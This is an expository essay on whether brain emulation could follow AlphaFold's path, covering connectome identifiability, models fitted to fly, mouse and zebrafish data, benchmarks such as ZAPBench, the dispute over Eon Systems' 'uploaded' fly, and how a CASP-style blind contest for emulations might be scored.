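Neuron A receives an input u and excites neuron B with strength m. Neuron B inhibits A with strength k. If both neurons stay above their thresholds, the rate model becomes:

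τ da/dt = −a − kb + u

τ db/dt = −b + ma

Once the activity settles, a = u/(1 + km) and b = ma. With u = 10, both neurons settle at 2 if m = 1 and k = 4. If m = 4 and k = 1, A still settles at 2 but B settles at 8. A's activity is also the same in both circuits at every moment before it settles, because it depends on k and m only through their product. A researcher who records only from A therefore can't tell the circuits apart, no matter how long the recording lasts or how much the input to A varies.

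Recording from B would distinguish the two circuits, and so would perturbing it. If the researcher gives B an extra input of 1, A drops from 2 to 1.2 in the circuit where k = 4, but only to 1.8 in the circuit where k = 1.

The neuroscientists Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied the same problem in larger networks that share a connectome. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory, a fixed wiring diagram often permits many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can identify the right one. In the fly vision models, for example, those in which T4c cells prefer upward motion also have the correct light and dark preferences in two of T4c's input cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, while those in which T4c cells prefer downward motion have these preferences reversed. Measuring T4c alone would therefore be enough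 to determine the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

It is harder to say how many neurons "a small subset" would be in a real brain, and the number probably depends on the circuit. In the two-neuron example, half of the neurons weren't enough.

Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, copied only which neurons were connected, and trained the copies on the same task. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, the median correlation between a neuron's activity in the copy and in the original was 0.85. At 80%, it was only 0.38. Sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do the task, which is encouraging because real brains are sparse. When the copies also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. However, these networks had no feedback loops, which are common in brains.

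An emulation may need only one of the many possible settings that produce the same behavior, provided the behavior stays the same in all the circumstances an animal might meet. Real neurons don't have unique settings either. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* notes that the number of open ion channels of a given kind can vary several-fold between neurons that behave alike. But the two circuits above behave alike only until something else drives B. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that models trained on the same kind of recordings can differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of interfering with the neurons, and that models with realistic biological constraints did better.

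Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters and that researchers also need targeted perturbations. A connectome would make those experiments more efficient. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring to guide estimates of how strongly each fly neuron affects the others, so that experimenters don't have to treat every pair as equally likely to interact.

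A network with the fly's wiring can learn tasks that no fly does if its connection strengths are free to change. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's connections but trained their strengths until the network could add numbers such as 38 and 45. In September 2026, social media filled with videos of fly connectomes playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how several of these systems worked and found that most don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one admitted that it had learned a single music track and couldn't play others. Success at a trained task is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal does, unless its individual neurons also match the animal's.

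### Fitting detailed neurons by gradient descent

The simplest way to fit a model is to change one number, run the simulation again, and keep the change if the result improves. With 100,000 unknown numbers, just finding out which way to move each one would take 100,000 extra runs.

A differentiable simulator avoids this the way AlphaFold's training did. After each run, it uses the chain rule from calculus to work backwards from the error and find whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it. One backward pass covers all the parameters and takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

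Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) applied this method to biophysically detailed models, which can divide a neuron into compartments and track its ion channels. Their simulator, Jaxley, can train models with about 100,000 parameters.

- Smooth equations. The neurons in Shiu's model jump from threshold to reset, and a jump has no useful slope. Ion channels open and close gradually, so detailed models have fewer problems here. Simple spiking models need a smooth approximation of the jump.
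- A target, which can be a recording or a task. Without one there is no error to reduce.
- Memory. The backward pass uses the intermediate states of the forward run, so the software has to store or recompute them. A long simulation of many neurons has a great many.
- The right ingredients. Gradient descent can adjust a connection but can't discover that neuropeptides exist. Randi and colleagues' fitted worm model was still poor for what may be this reason.

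The method also does not make a model identifiable. For the two-neuron circuit, it would find a pair of values with km = 4, but which pair would depend on where it started.

The most ambitious recent example is a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) combined wiring from electron microscopy, measurements of synapses and of each cell type's electrical properties, and large-scale recordings. Training took about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor. The model was trained only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it also reproduced responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. This is better evidence than a good fit to the training data, although the new tests were still about vision in the same small region.

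### How far this step resembles protein folding

Some of AlphaFold's conditions hold here. There are far too many combinations of parameters to try, and researchers can check a model's predictions by recording from neurons. The domain is also restricted, because brains reuse a limited set of cell types and connect them sparsely. That restriction reduced a million unknowns to 734 in the fly's visual system. When Lappalainen and colleagues treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, the predictions became about as bad as those from random values.

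Wiring data don't yet follow one standard. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compared maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Differences between reconstructions were about as large as differences between individual flies, and large enough to break trained models of the circuit. A model that works on one laboratory's map may therefore fail on another's only because the maps were reconstructed differently.

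A model has a clear objective only where biologists know what the circuit does. A computer can score how well a model detects motion, for example, but nobody can write down the task of an entire brain. Matching recorded activity is a more general objective, but it requires paired data on wiring and activity, which are scarce.

The input must determine the output, and this is the condition that fails outright for wiring. Anfinsen had shown that sequence determines structure for most proteins. The worm atlas is the closest equivalent to his experiments for a nervous system, and it suggests that wiring alone does not determine what neurons do. A connectome that included cell types, receptors and neuropeptides might contain enough information, but nobody has shown this for any animal.

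The fly models also differ from AlphaFold in that modellers have to build each one separately, from one circuit's wiring, whereas AlphaFold can predict the structures of new proteins without further training. A closer counterpart to AlphaFold would predict a neuron's time constant, threshold and synaptic strengths from its shape, connections and molecular labels, after training on neurons for which someone had measured all of these. A single fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, so one well-studied animal could in principle supply roughly as many examples as the Protein Data Bank did. These examples would be less varied than the proteins, because many of the neurons are near copies of one another. And if Currier and Clandinin are right that similar wiring doesn't imply similar responses, the molecular labels would have to supply much of the information.

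## Can models trained on brain recordings stand in for an emulation?

Some models of neural activity don't use a wiring map. Researchers record thousands of neurons while an animal watches something, then train an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from what the animal saw. They also train networks to predict a brain's future activity from its recent activity. No part of such a network represents a particular synapse, and training can produce any internal calculation that makes accurate predictions.

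Training a model on brain recordings avoids much of the work described so far, because nobody has to trace axons or guess neurons' thresholds. But such a model is a simulation, as AlphaFold is, so it is unclear how far it could replace an emulation.

### A mouse watching videos

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Each mouse sat on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos, while a microscope picked up the glow of neurons engineered to light up when active. The team's network has four modules:

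- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the picture on the screen falls on the mouse's retina.
- The modulation module takes the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is.
- The core combines the video with the mouse's state. It has a memory, so earlier frames affect its output, which is a set of 512 numbers for each location in the picture.
- The readout converts the core's output into a prediction for each neuron. It learns which location the neuron responds to and how much weight to give each of the 512 numbers there.

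The last step is a short formula:

predicted activity = exp(h · w + b)

Here h is the list of 512 numbers at the neuron's location, w is the neuron's own list of weights, and b sets its baseline. The exponential keeps the prediction positive.

Because all the neurons share the core, the team could train it on more than 900 minutes of recordings pooled from eight mice. They then froze it. To model a new mouse, they trained only the other three modules, using that mouse's responses to ordinary videos. With less than 30 minutes of recording per mouse, the median accuracy was above 0.65 for all four new mice, on a scale where 1 is the best any model could do. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recording to reach the same level.

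The team also tested the models on five kinds of stimulus not used in training, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. The models with the shared core did better on all of them. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of video recordings were enough for a median accuracy above 0.55, while models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. The models also reproduced a classic measurement, the angle of line or edge that a neuron responds to most strongly. For the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the median difference between model and mouse was 4 degrees.

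One of the modelled animals was the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex other researchers had imaged and traced. Wang and colleagues could therefore test whether a neuron's 512 weights, which describe what it responds to, also predict its visual area and cell type. Using only the weights, a simple classifier identified the correct visual area out of four 68% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the correct excitatory cell type out of 11 32% of the time, against 9%. The cell-type result may partly reflect depth, since cell types lie at different depths and deeper neurons give noisier recordings, but a classifier given both depth and the weights did better than one given depth alone. A companion study found that the weights also help predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for how close together they are.

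These results are impressive for a model trained without anatomical data, but they are far too weak to replace a scan because the classifier gets the cell type wrong about two-thirds of the time.

### The noise ceiling

The accuracy scores above are correlations, adjusted for noise. A neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way each time an animal sees the same clip. Synapses release their chemicals somewhat randomly, and the animal's state changes in ways that nobody measures. A model that predicted the neuron's average response perfectly would therefore still have a correlation below 1 with any real recording. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling:

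ceiling = √[S / (S + V/N)]

S is how much the neuron's true average response varies between stimuli. V is how much its response varies between repeats of the same stimulus, and N is the number of repeats the researchers average over. The normalised score is the raw correlation divided by the ceiling.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model predicts two neurons, and the researchers show each stimulus once.

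| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between stimuli (S) | 16 | 16 |
| Variation between showings (V) | 9 | 48 |
| Noise ceiling | √(16/25) = 0.80 | √(16/64) = 0.50 |
| Raw correlation | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Normalised score | 0.56/0.80 = 0.70 | 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 |

The model's raw correlation is higher for neuron A, but its predictions are much closer to the best possible for neuron B. If the researchers showed each stimulus ten times and averaged the responses, B's ceiling would rise to 0.88 and the raw correlation would rise from 0.45 to about 0.79, even though the model hadn't changed. We therefore can't compare raw correlations from two laboratories unless the noise and the number of showings are similar.

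Squaring a normalised correlation gives roughly the share of predictable variation that a model captures. The mouse model's score of 0.65 means it captures about 42%, so it has plenty of room to improve.

Normalised scores also have problems, partly because researchers often leave out neurons that respond too unreliably to score. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in mice and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. A good average score for those neurons is little evidence of how well a model predicts the rest. The formula also treats some non-random variation as noise. If a mouse responds differently to the second showing of an image because it remembers the first, averaging removes the difference, but an emulation of that mouse should reproduce it.

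Pooling neurons can also inflate a raw correlation. Some neurons are always more active than others, so a model that predicts only each neuron's usual activity can score a high correlation across the population without forecasting any change. The models of gene activity had the same problem. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting when neurons fire, therefore separately scores how well a model follows activity over time and how well it predicts the pattern across neurons.

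### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse model covers part of one sensory system, while the task in *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly a whole brain. The researchers recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours, taking a 3D image every 0.9 seconds. The fish, with its head fixed but its tail free to move, saw nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and flashes of light.

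A model receives either 4 steps of past activity (about 4 seconds) or 256 steps (about 4 minutes) and has to forecast the next 32 steps, which is about half a minute. It may also use information about what the fish sees. The score is the mean absolute error, calculated separately for each step ahead:

error = average over all neurons and test periods of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

For eight of the nine scenes, the team used the first 70% of the recording for training, the next 10% for choosing between models and the last 20% for testing. They kept the ninth entirely for testing. The answers are public, so ZAPBench is not a blind test.

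Two simple baselines show how much the models have learned. The first predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The second predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene. Most models beat both overall, but at 32 steps ahead with the short input, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second.

The best model for short inputs was a U-Net, an image-processing network that worked directly on the 3D video. With long inputs, most of the models did about equally well, including one that forecast each neuron's activity only from its own past activity. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest that the models aren't making good use of information from other neurons.

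*POCO* found much the same. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on recordings from fish, mice and worms, and scored it by how much lower its error was than the error from copying the last value. On two sets of single-cell fish recordings, it scored 0.429 and 0.251, while a version that used only each neuron's own history scored 0.417 and 0.254. Adding the other neurons' activity made little difference to the forecasts, even though neurons affect one another. One likely reason is that the glow fades slowly, so a neuron's brightness now is a good guide to its brightness a second later, whatever the other neurons are doing.

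*Aster* (2026) reports that the U-Net's error is 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead from the short input, the lowest of any model designed by people. The paper's AI system wrote a program that matched this figure with 190 times less computing power. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is noise, because most brain activity never repeats exactly. Scores from other recordings don't help answer this. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02, but for different fish and a different measure of activity.

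Zanichelli and colleagues think the main difficulty is how much data these models need. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of weather data, while ZAPBench contains two hours of brain recordings from one fish.

The ZAPBench team planned from the start to add the fish's wiring, since they had preserved and imaged the same brain. Researchers now have a draft connectome that appears to come from this fish, but no published ZAPBench score seems to use it yet. The best evidence on whether the wiring would help comes from a simulated fish.

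### When good predictions come from the wrong causes

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used an existing simulation of a young zebrafish that turns to follow moving stripes. Its visual circuit has only 36 units, and they knew every connection, so they could check whether a model had found the true mechanism. They had an AI system write and test hundreds of candidate models using activity from three patterns of motion, and kept a fourth for testing.

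The best model was almost perfect on the three familiar patterns, with roughly a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods. It did far worse on the fourth pattern. The team examined how the model's units influenced one another and found that it had largely missed the connections from one layer of the circuit to the next. It relied instead on connections within the second layer, which don't exist in the simulated fish.

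They then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which units connect but not how strongly. The new best model did much better on the unfamiliar pattern. It also correctly reproduced which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in estimating how the units affect one another was less than a thirtieth of the first model's.

The team also tested the true circuit's forecasts without its visual input. They were worse than a simple average of past activity, because activity in the circuit dies away without input, while using the average amounts to predicting that activity will continue. So a benchmark that gives models only past activity can rank the correct mechanism below a naive guess. ZAPBench does supply the visual scene, but a real fish also smells, hears and feels things that nobody recorded.

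This was an easy case for wiring because the team could observe all 36 units without noise, and the simulation has no neuropeptides or other signals that bypass the connections. In the real worm, wiring alone predicted signal strength poorly. The negative result is more likely to carry over to real brains, because noise and unrecorded neurons should make it even easier for a model to fit the data with the wrong causes.

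### The case for scaling up

Supporters of larger models point to the "bitter lesson", named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He observed that general methods that keep improving with more computing power tend to beat solutions designed for one problem. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues that there is no reason to expect neural data to be an exception, and cites protein structure prediction as a precedent. It calls for shared archives, more computing power than any one laboratory can afford, and professional engineers.

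The mouse model supports this view. Its accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training data, and removing the module for running speed and pupil size reduced accuracy by only 2.8%. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, neurons tend to act in collective patterns, and similar patterns appear in different animals doing the same thing. Data from one mouse can therefore help in modeling another, which is a plausible reason why pooling data across animals works.

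According to the same essay, such models probably won't explain much. They might remain "incredible prediction machines", or end up like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire it shows, so nobody learns anything from it. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, likewise warn that predictive success doesn't guarantee understanding.

That objection doesn't apply to emulation, because an emulation is meant to be as detailed as the brain and could run without anyone understanding it. But it does have to reproduce the causes of brain activity. The mouse model doesn't do this at the level of neurons, although *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast page from Stanford's neuroscience institute, Wu Tsai Neuro, says that foundation models "replicate the fundamental algorithms of brain activity". The model's neurons appear only as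 outputs of the core and have no effect on one another. Deleting a thousand of them leaves the predictions for the rest exactly the same, whereas deleting a thousand neurons from a mouse's visual cortex would change the activity of many others.

An emulation therefore needs the right mechanism, and accurate prediction is part of the evidence that it has it. Supporters of scaling could reply that a network able to predict the effects of every stimulus and every perturbation would have to contain something equivalent to the brain's causes. That may be true, but no existing dataset comes close to testing it. Current models learn mostly from recordings of animals held still in front of a screen. If a memory never affects the recorded activity, a model can't learn it.

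### What these models can contribute

Models like this could still save a lot of work in building an emulation. Recording has to stop before scanning begins, and the time available is short. For the mouse whose cubic millimetre was traced, training data averaged only 42 minutes per session. The shared core raised the median accuracy for these sessions from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The mouse is dead, but its model can still predict how its neurons would have responded to a new video. Someone fitting a circuit model to the wiring could use those predictions as extra targets. The circuit model would also learn the predictions' errors, much as GNoME learned the errors of its quantum calculations, so the final test should be against real recordings.

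Activity could also help to fill gaps in a map. A guess at cell type that is right 32% of the time isn't much use alone, but it could help to identify a cell when the images are ambiguous. *POCO* learned a description of each neuron that grouped neurons by brain region, though Duan and colleagues gave it no anatomical labels. *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026) recovers the connections between neurons from activity alone, but only in simulated neurons. Real recordings are noisier and usually miss many of the cells.

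These models may be most useful for designing experiments. A researcher can try thousands of stimuli on a model in an afternoon, pick the few that should drive a neuron most strongly, and test those in the limited time available with a living animal. The same approach can help with identifiability when two circuit models fit the existing recordings equally well. Researchers can search for a stimulus for which the two models predict different responses, then show it to the animal.

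Sometimes no stimulus will distinguish the two, as with the two-neuron circuits in the previous section. Researchers then have to switch a neuron on or off. They can't use the mouse model to choose which one, because its neurons don't affect one another. They need a model with connections between its neurons, even if many of the connection strengths are still guesses.

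## Could there be a blind test for brain emulations?

Biologists could trust AlphaFold 2's results because CASP had scored them against structures the entrants had never seen. Brain emulation has no such test. Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of standardised evaluation criteria as one of the field's main problems. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of activity.

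They do say what a model needs before it counts as an emulation at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's companion website, give five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
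- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which have a voltage and fire spikes but have no internal shape.
- It runs at the timescale of those spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second.

Even the first requirement is unsettled. The website defines "whole brain" as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the main report asks for 90% of the neurons. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the neurons in the FlyWire map, so it meets the report's definition but not the website's. It probably fails on cell types either way, because it gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant.

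All five requirements concern how people build a model, not how well it predicts anything. Shiu's team had to choose one number, the effect of a single synapse. If they had made it a hundred times smaller, signals would have died out almost immediately, but the model would have met just as many requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues accept this and treat faithfulness, or how closely a model's predictions match a real brain, as a separate measure, but they don't say how to calculate it. The requirements also don't include learning, so a model that can never form a memory could qualify.

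### Why a brain is harder to score than a protein

Researchers can score a protein prediction by measuring how far its coordinates are from those determined in a laboratory. A brain model is harder to score because it produces activity that changes from moment to moment, and the real brain wouldn't respond in exactly the same way twice. If researchers repeat a stimulus many times, they can allow for this variation by estimating a noise ceiling, the best score a model could achieve despite it. But they can't exactly repeat the experience of an animal that is free to move.

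Small errors can also grow. If an error doubles every d seconds, then after t seconds:

error = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a model starts with its activity wrong by 0.1%, and the error doubles every fifth of a second. After two seconds it has doubled ten times and is about 100%. The model is now doing something quite different from the animal, even if all its equations are right. (The numbers are invented. Real circuits vary, and some of them damp small differences.)

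The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares brain emulation to running a Nintendo 64 game on a laptop, where the game always behaves as it would on the original console. This works because a console is digital, so the emulator can start in exactly the same state, and each state always leads to the same next one. But nobody can measure a brain's state that precisely, and its synapses are partly random. A fair test would have to restart the model often from measured activity, or compare habits over many runs, such as how often a fly turns left.

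Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Suppose a neuron fires 0, 4, 0 and 4 spikes in four successive intervals, and researchers compare three models' predictions of those counts.

| | Predicted spikes | Average error | Correlation | Total spikes (correct: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | undefined | 8 |
| Model B | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Model C | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | −1 | 8 |

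Model A has the smallest error, though it misses the rhythm completely. Model B has a perfect correlation but far too many spikes. Model C gets the rhythm and the number of spikes right but is shifted by one interval, which gives it the worst error and the worst correlation. If the neuron drives a repetitive movement, C may well be the best of the three.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the usual measures can identify the right model. They replaced brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks, so they knew which candidate was correct. The measures' success varied a good deal, depending partly on which images the networks saw.

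Finally, everyone agrees that the positions of a protein's atoms matter, but there is no similar agreement about which details of a brain matter. Schons notes that there is no official list of the components an emulation must include. The choice depends partly on the emulation's purpose. Testing drugs on it requires the right receptors, but predicting where a fly will walk may not. Healthy flies also differ from one another in their ion channels, so a score that penalised every such difference would fail even a healthy fly.

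### How a wrong model could pass

The easiest test to run is to have models predict activity that the organisers have held back, as ZAPBench does with a zebrafish. A model can do well just because a neuron's brightness changes slowly, or while relying on connections that don't exist, as the best model of the simulated fish did. That model failed on an unfamiliar pattern of motion, so organisers should hold back whole kinds of stimulus as well as stretches of time.

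Predicting the effects of interfering with neurons is a harder test, because a model that has only learned which neurons tend to be active together can't tell which of them drives the others. But most interference has little visible effect, so a model that always predicted no response would be right about 94% of the pairs in the worm atlas. Many worm neurons also come in left and right versions, so if the released data include the left neuron's effects, a lookup table could copy them as its answer for the right one. The organisers would have to hold back the data for both, and they should also switch on several neurons at once, because a table of single-neuron effects doesn't cover combinations.

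An emulation of a particular animal should have that animal's memories. To test this, an experimenter could teach some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a different one, then scan their brains and ask entrants which odour each fly had learned to avoid. Someone guessing would be right about all of ten flies only once in 1,024 attempts. But if learning leaves a visible mark on a few known synapses, an image classifier could pass by finding the mark, without emulating the brain. A better test would require entrants to run their models, present both odours and see which one each model avoids. Even then, a good model might fail because the scan didn't capture the change that learning made.

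A test of learning over several days would cover a part of the brain's machinery that most models leave out. Scanning kills the animal, so researchers could only compare the emulation's progress with that of siblings given the same training, not with what the original would have learned. Almost any learning algorithm can produce a curve that rises at about the right speed, so the score would also have to measure whether the emulation makes the same mistakes as the animals, such as confusing the same odours and forgetting at the same rate.

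### What Eon's fly showed

Behaviour in a virtual body is the most convincing test to watch, but it is probably also the easiest for an inaccurate emulation to pass. The best-known example is the virtual fly that Eon Systems (2026) announced on 8 March as "a real uploaded animal", while noting that it can't form long-term memories. Co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote that its behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain’s own circuit dynamics" (quoted in Futurism).

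Two days later, the technical account from Eon Systems described a more modest role for the brain model:

| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What the engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A neuron type called oDN1 sets the forward speed | A controller moves the six legs |
| Turning | The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 steer | The same controller turns the body, by an amount the engineers chose |
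| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust excites touch neurons, which excite grooming commands | A controller makes the strokes |
| Eating | Sugar excites taste neurons, which excite the motor neuron MN9 | The body model makes the feeding movement |

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, but Eon's fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

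The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, similarly argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model that can already balance and walk will turn even a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The neurons that light up beside the fly in the video belong to a separate model of the visual system, not to the one that issues the commands.

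About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a walking virtual fly proves little. They connected a simulation of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. Then they used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a network that translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, thinks any random network connected this way might also make the fly walk. Benjamin Cowley, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests using random wiring as a control in all such work.

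Brunton's model may not match Eon's set-up exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, whereas Eon says it set the links by hand and trained the controllers to imitate real flies. Either way, the walking is evidence about the controllers rather than the brain.

Eating, by contrast, depends partly on the wiring. Shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu's brain model almost always stopped sugar from triggering MN9. A fly with a shuffled brain would probably still walk well but rarely eat in response to sugar. Eon could test this by running its fly with shuffled wiring and counting how often each behaviour happens at the right moment, but its technical account doesn't report such a comparison.

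The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, gave a figure of "91% behavior accuracy", but The Verge couldn't establish what it meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that the behaviour needed to be compared with real data on clearly defined metrics. The figure may come from Shiu's earlier paper, in which 91% of predictions agreed with experiment. If so, it describes the accuracy of the brain model without a body, mostly in predicting a single movement, the lifting of the proboscis.

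Some of the criticism went too far. According to The Verge, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the model lacks both neurotransmitters and connection strengths. Nobody measured the strengths, but the model does use predicted neurotransmitters.

Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by "uploaded" and told The Verge that there are levels of uploading. That defence would be reasonable if anyone had defined the levels beforehand. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

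Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. A test set by people with no stake in the result would be better. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report that defines a minimal brain emulation, and the report's website discloses that he holds equity in Eon.

Newer fly maps should make behaviour a better test. Mineault calls the nerve cord in the recent male map a potential game changer, because a simulated brain can now drive a virtual body through it. The fewer ready-made movements engineers supply, the more we could learn about a simulated fly's wiring from watching it walk.

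### A contest on CASP's plan

A contest like CASP could begin with the worm, whose neurons have the same names in every individual, and add the zebrafish later.

| | Worm | Zebrafish |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Connectomes, gene activity in each cell type, past recordings | Wiring and activity from several fish, and the wiring alone from one more |
| Withheld | How new worms respond when experimenters switch on neurons, singly and in pairs | The activity of the extra fish |
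| Task | Predict how strongly and how soon every other neuron responds | Predict how the fish's neurons respond to a set of scenes, some of them new |
| Repeats | The same neurons switched on several times in each worm, and in many worms | The same scenes shown many times to the same fish |

Entrants would submit a working program, which the organisers would run themselves. After the deadline, the organisers would randomly choose which neurons to switch on, then do the experiments. Nobody could leak the answers before the deadline, because they wouldn't exist yet. The published worm atlas couldn't serve as the hidden set, because entrants could already have seen it.

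Each entry would compete against some deliberately simple rivals. One would predict the average response every time, another would predict no response, and a third would run the same equations on shuffled wiring. The score could place each model between the best of these and a perfect one:

score = (E_base − E_model)/(E_base − D/2)

E_model is the model's average squared error, and E_base is the same measure for the best simple rival. To find D, the experimenters split the worms into two equal groups, average the responses within each group, and take the average squared difference between the two averages. D therefore includes noise from both groups. A perfect model would differ from the recordings by only one group's noise, so the formula halves D. If E_base is 0.50, D is 0.20 and E_model is 0.30, the score is (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.5. A model no better than the best simple rival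 would score 0, and a perfect one would score about 1.

The repeat experiments the organisers need depend on what the entrants claim to have built. Differences between individuals count as noise for a model of a typical worm, but a copy of one particular fish is supposed to capture how that fish differs from others, so the repeats have to come from the same fish. A second laboratory should also repeat some of the experiments, in case the models have learned the quirks of one microscope.

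The zebrafish task is closer to AlphaFold's, since entrants would receive the wiring of a new brain and have to predict what it does, but it would be very hard to run regularly. CASP needed almost no extra experiments to get its answers because laboratories were solving the structures anyway, whereas no one finishes a new fish connectome every two years. The worm contest needs only new recordings, so it could plausibly run every two years, as CASP does.

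### Existing proposals

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the project behind the 2025 report, proposes metrics and benchmarks for around $100,000, a "Kaggle for Brain Emulation" for around $1 million, and an X-Prize-style challenge for around $10 million. The second, named after a website that hosts data science competitions, would be a continuous public competition on neuroscience datasets. The summary doesn't specify what entrants would predict or how their entries would be scored.

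A continuous contest gives faster feedback than CASP's two-year rounds, but if people can submit as often as they like against the same hidden answers, they can use the scores to work out the answers. Fresh experiments would solve this, though they would probably cost more than the contest website.

The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a contest that uses virtual brain tissue instead of real brains. As *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes it, software grows tissue with a known circuit and function, then produces the images and recordings that a laboratory might have obtained from it. Entrants try to reconstruct the circuit from these data. The foundation says the most important part of the evaluation is whether the reconstruction performs the hidden function. A separate score compares its wiring with the original's. The tasks get harder with each level. According to a July 2026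 copy of the foundation's *Challenge Level 1*, the first dataset wasn't available yet.

Virtual tissue is cheap to produce, and its designers know everything about it, whereas no one knows everything about a real brain. A method that can't recover a simple virtual circuit is unlikely to recover a real one. But success would be much weaker evidence that the method works on real brains, because virtual tissue contains only the biology its designers thought to include. If they left out neuropeptides, a method that ignores them could get a perfect score and then fail on a real worm.

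The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes another way to rate brain models, the "measurement-defined emulation scale". It relates the fidelity a model could achieve to how detailed, complete and up to date its underlying measurements are, rather than to its number of neurons. This would help identify large models that are mostly guesswork, but it can't show whether a model built on good data makes good predictions.

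### Would partial tests be enough?

A field doesn't have to agree on what an emulation is before running contests. CASP tested only whether a program predicted a protein's final shape correctly, not whether it captured how proteins fold, and that was enough to produce AlphaFold. The Carboncopies Foundation cites ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs whose annual contest drove progress in computer vision although it covered only a small part of what vision does. On this view, a good worm contest would improve worm models even if no one could say how close they were to a full emulation.

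This is convincing for the tools. Modellers need to know whether adding neuropeptides improves their predictions, and they can find out with a partial test. But a partial test can mislead. High scores on the tracing benchmark SNEMI3D and in the Virtual Cell Challenge didn't always mean that a program was good at the real task.

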